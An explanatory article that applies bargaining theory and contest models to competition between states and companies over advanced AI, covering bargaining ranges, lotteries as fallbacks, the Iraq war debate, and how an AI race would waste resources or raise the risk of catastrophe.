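# Compromise or costly conflict: bargaining theory and the contest over advanced AI

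## What do rivals over advanced AI face if they do not compromise?

Bargaining theory studies parties who could share something they all want but may fail to agree on how to share it. It is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John Nash formalized it in 1950. Political scientists have since used it to explain why states go to war, and a smaller group of writers has applied it to advanced artificial intelligence, where states, companies and groups with different values compete over which goals the most capable systems will serve.

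Much of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A party that built such a system first and could direct it might gain enough economic and military power to settle many other disputes in its own favour. That prospect gives everyone else a reason to speed up their own work, obstruct the leader, or negotiate.

### The rivals and the prize

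The rivals may be states, such as the United States and China, the companies that build the largest models, or coalitions. A coalition could be an alliance of governments, a state and its own firms, or people in many countries who share a religion or a moral outlook. Some rivals mostly want money or security. Others disagree about what a good future looks like. For example, one may want AI to expand individual freedom, while another wants it to protect a tradition.

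The rivals compete for a prize, which is control over advanced AI and its benefits. The whole prize is scaled to equal 1, or 100 where percentages are easier to read. A settlement, also called a deal or compromise, is a division of the prize that the rivals agree on without a race or a fight.

The most direct way to divide the prize is to divide the purpose of a single system. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe two or more principals, who may be individuals, companies or states, considering whether to build or obtain one AI system that acts for all of them. The simplest objective for such a system is a weighted sum, $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$, in which $U_1$ and $U_2$ measure how well an outcome serves each principal. The negotiation is then about the weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the system counts a gain to one principal one and a half times as heavily as an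 equal gain to the other. (This simple form is adequate only while the principals share the same beliefs about the world.)

Rivals who would never share an AI system could still divide other things. The leader could pay the others a fixed share of the income from AI. The parties could split computing power, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. One party could hold a veto over particular uses, such as weapons, and have no say over other uses. Or each could have its own domain, a territory or field of activity in which its values govern.

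Control may still look indivisible, something that one party has and the others lack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) argues that this is less of a problem in disputes between states than it looks, because most disputes have many dimensions and states can trade one issue against another or pay. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon concedes that in practice intermediate solutions are often out of reach. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed that the two candidates reign in turns, because alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. Quarrels over values may resemble the Spanish throne more than Louisiana.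 Income and computing power are easy to divide, but a public that regards one of its values as sacred may not let its government weigh that value against anything else.

### Three ways the contest can end

Rivals over advanced AI could agree to a settlement, in which each receives a share, or to a fair lottery, a random draw that wastes nothing and gives each an equal chance of the whole prize, after which the winner's values rule. If they arrange neither, they are left with a race or a fight. In a race, they compete without violence to build advanced AI first, giving up money and safety for speed. In a fight, they use force. Fearon describes war as a "costly lottery", and the description also fits a race, because each side wins with some probability and part of the prize is lost whoever wins.

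| | Settlement | Fair lottery | Race or fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival gets | A sure share | Everything or nothing, at equal odds | Everything that remains or nothing, at odds that depend on strength |
| What happens to the prize | It stays whole | It stays whole | Part of it goes to waste |
| Whose consent it takes | Every rival's | Every rival's | Nobody's |
| What makes the result stick | Some way of enforcing the terms | Some way of enforcing the draw | The winner's strength |

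Rivals can settle or hold a draw only if they agree to, but a race begins as soon as one party speeds up and another decides that it cannot wait. Even a war may start without either side deciding to have one. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, give the example of the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. The French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts there to stake a claim, and neither wanted to fight. Local decision makers caused a clash anyway, and neither side then felt able to back down.

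### Putting a value on a gamble

Theorists use expected utility to compare a sure share with a gamble. Utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Critch and Russell give an example in which Alice's utility is 0 if she gets no cake, 20 if she gets half and 30 if she gets all of it. If she and Bob toss a fair coin for the whole cake, her expected utility is ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15, while half a cake for certain gives her 20. She gets half a cake on average either way, but she prefers the sure half because the first half adds 20 to her utility and the second adds only 10. This preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average is called risk aversion. If the whole cake were worth 40 to her, she would be risk-neutral and would not care whether they split the cake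 or tossed for it.

Bob values cake the same way Alice does, so both would rather split it than flip a coin for it. A fight that each is equally likely to win is worse for both than the coin flip, because some of the cake is ruined in the fight.

It is unclear whether real rivals resemble Alice and Bob. Fearon finds risk aversion plausible for state leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception, because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. He compares a leader who enjoys gambling with them to a compulsive gambler. He also points out that attitudes to risk depend on how the stakes are measured. A government may see little use in a second trillion dollars of AI income but still care as much about the second half of the world's future as about the first.

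### Why the lottery is the usual yardstick, and why it is the wrong fallback

Theorists often judge whether a compromise is fair by comparing it with a lottery over who gets to decide. This is reasonable when people disagree about values and recognise no neutral judge, because a lottery treats everyone alike and takes no view on whose values are better. A compromise passes the test if everyone prefers it to the lottery.

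*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) turns this test into a voting rule. Each voter submits a "consensus" ballot and a "fall-back" ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, one randomly drawn fall-back ballot decides. The paper's "benchmark lottery" picks a random voter's favourite option. If some option is better for everyone than this lottery, the voters can all name it on their consensus ballots, and none has a reason to defect.

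The same device appears in moral philosophy. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat the moral theories a person is undecided between as if they were bargainers. One fallback they use if the bargaining fails is a "random dictator", a single theory chosen at random to decide. In writing about AI, the essay *Even if we lose, we win* starts with two agents tossing a coin for money. It replaces the toss with a promise by the winner to pay the loser, so that each agent always gets what the toss would have given them on average. The essay then applies the idea to a gamble between humanity and a misaligned AI.

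Under the voting rule, if the voters fail to agree, somebody draws a ballot at random and an authority enforces the result. Rivals over advanced AI have no institution to draw a name and hand over the technology, so they would not face a lottery if they failed to compromise.

A strong rival would also refuse to settle the contest by an even draw unless the race were likely to be very destructive. If it put its chance of winning the race at 70 per cent, the draw would lower that chance by 20 percentage points. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) reports a mild version of this reluctance in an experiment with real payments. A sizable fraction of participants preferred a chance-based method to plurality voting for allocating money, but those in the majority strongly favoured majority methods. Lay participants dividing small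 sums are weak evidence about governments, though those in the majority had a similar incentive to avoid leaving the outcome to chance.

Even if the rivals held the draw, the loser would have to stand by while the winner took everything, and a loser with a fair chance of winning a fight would be tempted to fight. Baliga and Sjöström credit this objection to the political scientist Robert Powell, who argues that a coin toss can in theory allocate something indivisible, but the parties may have no way to commit to the result. Baliga and Sjöström add that pride or ideology can rule out a coin toss from the start.

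Lotteries sometimes replace violence. Fearon cites Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars among their families by drawing lots for construction contracts. But a family that lost one draw could hope to win a later one, whereas a draw for control of superintelligence might never be repeated.

If the fallback is a race or a fight instead of the lottery, the rivals have more to gain together from a deal, because either one wastes part of the prize. But their prospects without a deal are also no longer equal. A party that would do better in a race or a fight can hold out for more, so a settlement that every rival prefers to conflict may still seem unfair to an impartial observer.

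### Where the idea comes from

Baliga and Sjöström trace the formal approach to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which treated conflicts as bargaining problems. Both sides gain from a good joint outcome, but each wants the larger share. Tough tactics win a larger share if the opponent gives way and lead to war if the opponent does not. In an ordinary sale, by contrast, a buyer and seller who fail to agree walk away.

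Fearon argued in a 1995 article that a war can be a worthwhile gamble for both sides and still be wasteful. Whatever division the war leads to, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without the losses of fighting. Since they know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, an explanation of war has to show what kept them from striking a bargain first, not just that each had something to gain from fighting. Fearon was responding to the many historians and political scientists who held that most wars needed no special explanation, because leaders wanted them and judged them to be worthwhile gambles.

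Yudkowsky (2004) came to a similar worry about AI by a different argument. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes then agreed. One of his aims was to "Avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", meaning the procedure with which the AI starts. He argued that a programmer who may not name himself as the beneficiary, and who has to give advice that an enemy programmer would also follow, will end up advising that the AI take everyone into account. He thought that even terrorists writing a superintelligence would give an American atheist that advice, and ought to follow it themselves, if they were cautious enough to fear their own mistakes.

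Yudkowsky's proposal tries to remove the reason for a contest, whereas a settlement divides what the contest is about, and it does so by assumption. He sets aside every project whose builders want to take over the world, then says he does not know whether the remaining ones would have anything to fight over. The rivals he sets aside are the ones who make the problem hard. Even among the others, some differences would go unresolved, because Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, limits the AI to what most people would predictably want in common. Yudkowsky called his essay obsolete while he was still writing it. He also did not want a rule requiring compromise in the AI's starting procedure, because such a rule is very hard to remove once people can remove it only by compromising.

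Critch and Russell brought the two lines of thought together. They imagine two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy a very powerful autonomous AI system jointly. If the nations cannot agree on the system's policy, separate systems become more attractive, and an arms race may follow in which each nation has less time to make its own system safe. Critch says he wrote the paper mainly to avert such races. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* raises the same concern about groups. It argues that people who insist on building their own current values into AI are more likely to neglect safety and fight for control, and that a target everyone finds acceptable makes cooperation more likely.

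### The claim and the obstacles to it

Given this history, rivals over advanced AI should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to a race or a fight, because conflict is wasteful. Risk aversion strengthens this argument, which assumes that the prize is divisible enough and that the rivals do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

Wars still happen, and three of the obstacles that lead to them could also prevent a deal over AI. The first is mutual optimism, where the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, so together they demand more than there is to share. The second is private information, where each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff about them. Fearon treats these two as one mechanism, because he holds that fully rational parties can be mutually optimistic only if they have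 private information. If leaders misjudge their chances for other reasons, optimism is a separate obstacle. The third is the commitment problem. A deal that is good for both sides today fails if one of them would later gain by breaking it, and a rival that expects the other to own a superintelligence by then has reason to doubt that anyone could enforce the deal.

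## Why should there be a deal that both sides prefer to a fight?

Fearon used a short piece of algebra to argue that two states in a dispute can both do better by making a deal than by fighting. The same steps apply to two rivals, A and B, competing over advanced AI, whether they race or go to war.

### The range, step by step

Let $x$ be A's share of the prize in a settlement, so B's share is $1 - x$. If the two fight instead, A wins with probability $p$, B wins with probability $1 - p$, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting costs A an amount $c_A$ and B an amount $c_B$, win or lose. These costs are measured on the same scale as the prize, so a cost of 0.1 is as bad for a party as losing a tenth of the prize.

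On average, then, A gets from a fight

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 - c_A = p - c_A.$$

This is A's reservation value, the smallest sure share it would accept rather than fight. The same sum for B gives $1 - p - c_B$. B therefore accepts any settlement in which $1 - x$ is at least $1 - p - c_B$, which means that B will let A have any share up to $p + c_B$. Both sides accept when

$$p - c_A \le x \le p + c_B.$$

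The shares that satisfy this condition make up the bargaining range. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, the total the two sides would lose by fighting.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A then expects 0.5 from a fight and B expects 0.3. These add up to only 0.8 because the fight destroys 0.2 of the prize. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A gets 0.55, A is 0.05 better off than in a fight and B is 0.15 better off. At either end of the range, one side is indifferent between the deal and the fight.

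Fearon illustrates the same argument with money. Two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

In both examples, each side would rather fight than get nothing, but neither has a reason to fight while a split inside the range is available.

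A change in relative strength shifts the range of deals both sides prefer to a fight, but doesn't change its width. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the range moves from 0.5–0.7 to 0.7–0.9, still 0.2 wide. In *Paradigm Shift*, a review of where the theory stands, Lake and Wan (2025) write that power affects who gains more from a settlement, but not how likely war is.

The width of the bargaining range depends on the value of the prize, because $c_A$ and $c_B$ measure costs relative to the value of winning. Fearon notes that two states with little to gain from beating each other have large costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage. Advanced AI has the opposite effect, because a very valuable prize makes the relative costs small. If a race would cost A $100 billion, that is a tenth of a prize worth $1 trillion, but only 0.002 of a prize worth $50 trillion. Rivals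 who believe that superintelligence will decide everything would see almost no range if they stood to lose only money. The argument is much stronger if a race also endangers the prize, for example through an accident that ruins it for the winner too.

### What the algebra takes for granted

The derivation uses five assumptions, and most of the debate about AI rivals is over whether they hold.

| Assumption | Why the derivation needs it | Question that turns on it |
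|---|---|---|
| A contest is costly | The costs are the width of the range | What would an AI race or war destroy? |
| Neither side likes risk | A gambler may want more than its average result before it gives up the gamble | How do a deal, a fair lottery and a fight compare for risk-averse rivals? |
| The two sides agree on the odds | If A puts its own chance at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, they demand at least 0.7 and 0.5, which is more than the whole prize | What if both sides expect to win? Why don't the rivals show each other how strong they are? |
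| The prize is divisible | Some available division has to fall inside the range | Why might a promise to share the gains not be believed? |
| Both sides keep their promises | A share is worth $x$ only to a party that will receive it | Why might a promise to share the gains not be believed? Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project? What could make a settlement hold? |

Fearon thinks his assumptions about odds, risk and divisibility are mild. Even if two states disagree about the odds, he argues, rational leaders know there is only one true probability. They should therefore know that some deal exists that both would prefer to a fight, though they may be unable to tell which.

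If a prize can be divided only into large pieces, there may be no division that both sides prefer to a fight. Suppose the rivals could give A everything, half or nothing. If A's chance of winning is 0.65 and fighting costs each side 0.1, both sides prefer a deal that gives A between 0.55 and 0.75 of the prize, and none of the three options falls in that range. If fighting costs each side 0.2, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.85 and includes the half. Powell (2006) argues that the bargaining range is not empty even when no division falls inside it, because the rivals could draw lots, here with a 65 per cent chance for A. But they may have no way to hold the loser to the result.

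The algebra also assumes that peace costs nothing. Slantchev's lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005) list "costs of peace" as a reason why rational parties might fight, along with private information, broken promises and indivisible stakes. Suppose a settlement over AI obliged each rival to spend 0.05 on inspecting the other and on staying ready to resume the race. In the example with $p = 0.6$, A would then need a share of at least 0.55 and B would concede at most 0.65, so the range would be half as wide. If peace cost each side 0.1, as much as fighting, no deal would be better for both sides than a fight.

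Lake and Wan trace assumptions like these to the economist Ronald Coase, who in 1960 described the conditions under which bargaining wastes nothing: a framework of legal liability, perfect information and no cost of reaching a deal. Two companies in one country come closer to meeting these conditions than two governments do, because a court can make the companies keep a contract.

### Who gets the surplus?

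The 0.2 that a deal saves is called the surplus. Every deal in the range saves all of it, but how the rivals share it depends on how they bargain.

Fearon models a take-it-or-leave-it offer in which A changes the situation however it likes, and B must either accept the change or go to war to reverse it. If A knows all the numbers, it takes 0.7 and keeps the whole surplus. B is left with 0.3, which is what it expects from fighting. If B moved first, A would end up with 0.5. Moving first is therefore worth a fifth of the prize here, and this advantage doesn't depend on who would win a war. A company that released a very powerful system and left its competitors to adapt would be making this kind of offer.

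The Nash bargaining solution describes a more balanced outcome. It picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. In the example the product is $(x - 0.5)(0.7 - x)$, which equals 0.0075 if A gets 0.55 or 0.65 and peaks at 0.01 if A gets 0.6. So the sides split the surplus equally, and A gets its 0.5 plus 0.1 while B gets its 0.3 plus 0.1. Nash started from a few conditions that a reasonable division should meet, for instance that it leaves no gain unused and treats two parties in identical positions identically, and proved that only this formula meets them all.

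For risk-neutral rivals, the formula gives A the midpoint of the range, $p + (c_B - c_A)/2$. If their costs are equal, each side's share equals its chance of winning. If $p$ is 0.6 and a fight would cost B 0.2 and A 0.1, A gets 0.65, because B would suffer more from a fight and so is in a weaker position to refuse a deal. In a contest over AI, a rival that takes the dangers of a race more seriously counts them as a larger cost. It therefore settles for less than a reckless rival with the same chance of winning, and it has a reason to hide how worried it is.

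### How a quarrel over the surplus can waste it

Inside the range, any gain for A is a loss for B, so the rivals can agree that fighting is foolish and still fight. Suppose A publicly demands 0.7 and B publicly demands 0.5, each in a way that would make backing down humiliating. Each demand is reasonable on its own, because the other side would do no worse by giving in than by fighting. But the demands add up to 1.2, more than the total of 1, and if neither side gives in, A ends up with 0.5 on average and B with 0.3.

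A fight can also result from a calculated risk. Fearon points out that a larger demand raises the risk of war but brings a larger gain if the other side gives way. Suppose A thinks that a fight would cost B 0.3 with 60 per cent probability and 0.1 otherwise. B would accept a deal that gives A up to 0.9 in the first case and up to 0.7 in the second. If A asks for 0.7, B accepts either way. If A asks for 0.9, it gets 0.9 with 60 per cent probability and otherwise a fight worth 0.5 to A, for an average of $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$. A does better to ask for 0.9, even though it knows this means a 40 per cent chance of a fight.

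The rivals in this example agree about the odds of winning. A makes the risky demand because its cost of fighting is low. If a fight would cost A 0.3 instead of 0.1, asking for 0.9 would be worth only 0.66 on average, and A would make a safer demand. Fearon proves more generally that A's best demand usually carries some risk of war, as long as A's costs are not too large and it cannot learn B's.

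Rivals can also waste the surplus without fighting. If A spends 0.04 on computing power that raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, the whole range moves 0.1 in its favour. If B then spends 0.04 to bring that chance back to 0.6, the range returns to where it started, and the two have wasted 0.08, or two fifths of what a deal could save. So part of an AI race might be a contest for bargaining position among parties who all expect to settle.

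### Strength and fairness

A deal inside the range reflects what each side could do to the other, whether or not it is fair. With a 0.6 chance of winning and costs of 0.1, A would barely accept an even split. If A's chance were 0.7, the range would run from 0.6 to 0.8, so A would refuse an even split and B would get at most 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would get on average from a fair lottery.

More destructive conflicts make an even split possible again. If fighting reduced each side's expected payoff by 0.25, A's range would run from 0.45 to 0.95, which includes 0.5 but also very unequal deals. The Nash solution would still give A 0.7.

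People with no power to fight get nothing from the bargain. If A faces a group that has no chance of winning and no way of hurting A, then A's chance of winning is 1 and its cost of fighting is 0, so its reservation value is the whole prize. If the group could do A some damage, say 0.05, A would be willing to give up as much as 0.05 to avoid a fight. But if the group would lose anything by resisting, it would be worse off fighting than accepting nothing, so A has little reason to believe its threats. Countries that have no AI industry and control nothing that AI developers need have almost no power to fight, and future generations and animals have none. Future generations and animals receive something only if a party to the bargain cares about them and gives them part of its own share.

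The calculation also leaves out the losses of outsiders. If a race between two states endangered the rest of the world, a deal would save much more than $c_A + c_B$, but the outsiders' losses would not make the two states any more willing to settle. Losses inside a country can be left out in the same way. Fearon mentions the argument that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, and he calls such mechanisms very important, but he leaves them out of his article. In the example, if each leader felt only a fifth of the country's cost, the range of deals that both leaders preferred to a fight would run from 0.58 to 0.62, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for their citizens.

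A defender of the model can answer that it is meant to predict what rivals will accept, not what they deserve. This defense works as long as nobody uses the model to give advice. Someone who urges a weak party to take 0.4 because a fight would give it 0.3 is right about the party's interests, but has not shown that 0.4 is fair. A practice of dividing the prize by strength also gives every party a reason to become stronger before the talks, which in AI means developing it faster.

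### Do real rivals behave like this?

Lake and Wan describe the bargaining account as the established theory of war, used for civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism as well as wars between states. They also point out that war is rare and that most pairs of states never fight, including some with real conflicts of interest. We would expect this if deals usually exist, but also if most states had too little at stake to fight. Lake and Wan think the main challenge to the theory is doubt about whether decision makers are rational.

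The sociologist Michael Mann has such doubts. His *Explaining the Irrationality of War* says that the Roman Senate debated war at length, but that the senators talked about the profit they expected and ignored the cost. In the model, two governments that both ignored their costs would see the range of deals as the single point $x = p$. The other deals would still exist, and a mediator who drew attention to the costs could help the governments find them. Mann also stresses how unpredictable battle is, and says that unexpected terrain or enemy positions decided six of the seven biggest battles of the Hundred Years' War. This is a weaker objection because the model already treats war as a gamble, but unpredictability makes it harder for the two sides to agree on the odds.

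The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner disputes that rational parties with the same information must agree on those odds. He observes that sports commentators share excellent information and still predict different winners. Fearon accepts that analysts can reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, but he classes this as bounded rationality, meaning limits on how well people can reason, and leaves it outside his theory. Kirshner's article *The Economic Sins of Modern IR Theory and the Classical Realist Alternative* (2015) traces the assumption of agreement to rational expectations, a theory from macroeconomics. He argues that the 2008 financial crisis exposed the theory's limits and that it suits international politics even less than economics. His objection seems especially strong for AI, because forecasters have no record of earlier races to superintelligence, whereas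 sports commentators can check their predictions against thousands of past games.

Other critics question how much the theory can explain. Walt (1999) reports the complaint that rational choice theory, the wider family of models that includes this one, has produced few important new hypotheses or well-tested predictions. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, the model can help identify what makes conflict over AI more likely, but it cannot predict whether two particular rivals will fight.

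### The argument over Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq became the main test case. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, agreed that the theory draws attention to a real problem, since Iraq could not convincingly promise to stay disarmed, but he judged the theory inadequate. In his account, both governments deluded themselves, the Bush administration saw Saddam Hussein as uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send a clear signal to several audiences at once. The theory also leaves out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after winning. Lake called for a new theory based on how people actually behave.

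Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War*, replied that a rational government could have made the same choice. Washington feared that Iraq might secretly build nuclear weapons, which would have quickly changed the balance of power. It expected to lose little in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it trusted its intelligence agencies less to detect such threats in time. It did not attack North Korea, which had a real nuclear weapons programme, because North Korea could have done heavy damage to the United States and its allies. Misjudgments played a part, but in their view the war could have happened without them.

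Lake replied to Debs and Monteiro that a rational model is not right just because it predicts the war. He thought the administration was already convinced that Iraq was building weapons, so uncertainty could not have been the cause. He also said that it had counted the cost of removing Saddam but not the cost of what came after. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not certain Iraq was arming, and that their problem was being unable to rule it out.

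The model can represent Lake's point about costs. Suppose a strong state would win with probability 0.95 and thinks a war would cost it 0.05, when the true figure is 0.3. It will refuse any share below 0.9, although it would do better to accept any share above 0.65 than to fight. But the model cannot explain why the state misjudged the cost. Debs and Monteiro similarly concede that the rationalist framework cannot explain where preferences come from. With AI, people disagree about how much the prize is worth and how dangerous a race would be, and the model takes both as given.

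Scholars also disagree about what the United States wanted. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023), a review of the research, describes the main divide as between explanations based on security and explanations based on hegemony, meaning dominance over other states. If Washington wanted a war to display its power, fighting had a benefit that no Iraqi concession could replace. Even then, there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to war unless one side gains more from fighting than the other loses. If A gained 0.05 from being seen to fight and B lost 0.1, then with $p = 0.6$ any share for A between 0.65 and 0.7 would still suit both.

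Saddam had several audiences, and the contest over AI may have more than two rivals, which poses a harder problem. Suppose three equal rivals each have a one-third chance of winning a prize worth 1 in a three-way fight that would cost each of them 0.05. Each expects about 0.28 from fighting, so a deal among all three would save 0.15 in total. Suppose also that any two of them together could beat the third with probability 0.8, at the same cost each. That pair would expect 0.7 between them. However the three divide the prize, at least one pair gets no more than two thirds of it, so that pair would expect more from fighting the third together, provided they trusted each other to share the winnings.

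## What would an AI race or war destroy?

In the examples above, each side loses a tenth of the prize if they fight. Rivals in a race or war over advanced AI could lose much more or much less, and the more they would lose, the more room they have for a deal. They can lose in four ways. Each side can spend money on speed that the other then matches. They can give up safety to save time. They can sabotage or attack each other. And the winner can lose control of the AI it has built, which would harm the loser too.

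### Spending that cancels out

Economists use contest models to study rivals who spend money to improve their odds. In the simplest one, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, A spends $a$, B spends $b$, and A wins a prize worth 1 with probability $a/(a+b)$. A therefore expects

$$\frac{a}{a+b} - a.$$

A little more spending raises A's chance of winning at the rate $b/(a+b)^2$, so A keeps spending until that rate falls to 1, the cost of one more unit. Two equal, risk-neutral rivals spend the same amount, so $b = a$ and the rate becomes $1/(4a)$, which equals 1 when each spends a quarter of the prize. Each then wins half the time, as if neither had spent anything, and together they have wasted half the prize's value. Three equal rivals would each spend two ninths of the prize's value and waste two thirds of it in total.

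These figures depend on how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. If the odds followed the square roots of $a$ and $b$ instead, each of two rivals would spend only an eighth of the prize's value.

In this model, a race wastes just as much when some of the spending is useful, as when a data centre built for the race can also serve customers. If half of every dollar comes back as useful capacity, speed is cheaper, so each rival spends half the value of the prize instead of a quarter and still loses a quarter of it.

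A budget limit reduces the waste. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, cites estimates that AI could be worth $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide and a 2023 projection of about $200 billion a year in private investment. Even five times that investment would be only 4 to 6 per cent of a single year's value. If the prize is many years of such income, no rival can raise a quarter of it, and the spending that rivals cancel out will probably be one of the smaller losses.

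### Safety given up for speed

Rivals can also gain speed by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice, and later race models build on it. Each of $n$ teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and $1 - e$ to every other team, where $e$ measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

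Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so the gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability $1/n$, so the loss is $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance at

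$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if that number is above 1.

Take two bitter enemies, so $e = 1$, and set $\mu = 1$, which means that dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in capability. Each team then chooses $s = 1/2$, and the race ends in disaster half the time. On average half the prize disappears, as much as in the spending contest, although nobody has spent anything extra. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety and the danger vanishes. (Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams usually take more risks when they know more about one another.)

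The danger is so high partly because a team with $e = 1$ considers a hated rival's working AI as bad as a disaster, the worst outcome in the model. Governments that expect a disaster to kill their own citizens would take more care.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how racing affects the speed and danger of a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize the labs' joint payoff would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut that probability to 4.1 per cent, because safety research would have time to accumulate before the systems became most dangerous. Forcing every racing lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would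 cut the probability only to 53.6 per cent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and calls them illustrative. He also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore helps to explain why labs would race this hard, but can't show that they do. Each lab wants the prize and counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Gan attributes 65 per cent of the extra risk in the main scenario to the contest for the prize. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 per cent.

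*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it exposed the player to a growing risk, capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The experimenters concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not only a taste for risk, can lead people to unsafe choices. The danger in the experiment fell only on the player who chose it, whereas in a real race others would share it, which gives each developer less reason to be careful.

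### Sabotage and war

Sabotage resembles spending that cancels out, except that the rivals destroy each other's work instead of matching it. If each disables a fifth of the other's computing power, their odds of winning stay the same, but both have less to work with.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in this position. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of a first strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once the two countries also face risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

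War would destroy far more than sabotage, and a race could make it more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, possibly including decisions about nuclear weapons. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two sides could go to war with each believing it had a good chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues also note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a crisis could turn into a war between the United States and China. Such a war could destroy chip factories that both countries rely on, leaving even the winner with less.

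Since a race may never lead to war, the cost to include is the damage multiplied by its probability. Suppose a race has a 5 per cent chance of turning into a war that would cost each side twice the value of the prize. That adds 0.1 to each side's cost, as much as the whole cost of fighting in the earlier examples. (Whether a state would really attack a rival's AI project is a question in its own right.)

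### Losing control of the AI

If nobody can control the winner's AI, both sides lose. Let $r$ be the probability that a race ends this way, whoever wins, and let the catastrophe be as bad for A as losing $L_A$ times the prize. With a chance $p$ of winning, A expects

$$(1 - r)p - rL_A = p - r(p + L_A),$$

so the danger costs A $r(p + L_A)$. The same sum for B gives $r(1 - p + L_B)$. Together they make

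$$r(1 + L_A + L_B),$$

which is the width that this danger adds to the bargaining range.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe when the winner has raced. If the rivals are equally matched and each thinks a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (both values of $L$ are 1), a race costs each of them 0.225 and leaves each with an expected payoff of 0.275. Both would do better with any deal that gives A between 0.275 and 0.725. If both values of $L$ are 3, each expects slightly less than zero from racing, and would rather let the other have the whole prize than race, provided the other could build the AI safely.

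This loss grows with the value of the prize, unlike fixed spending on chips. Even if the rivals care only about the prize and both values of $L$ are 0, a 15 per cent chance of ruining it means an expected loss of 15 per cent of its value.

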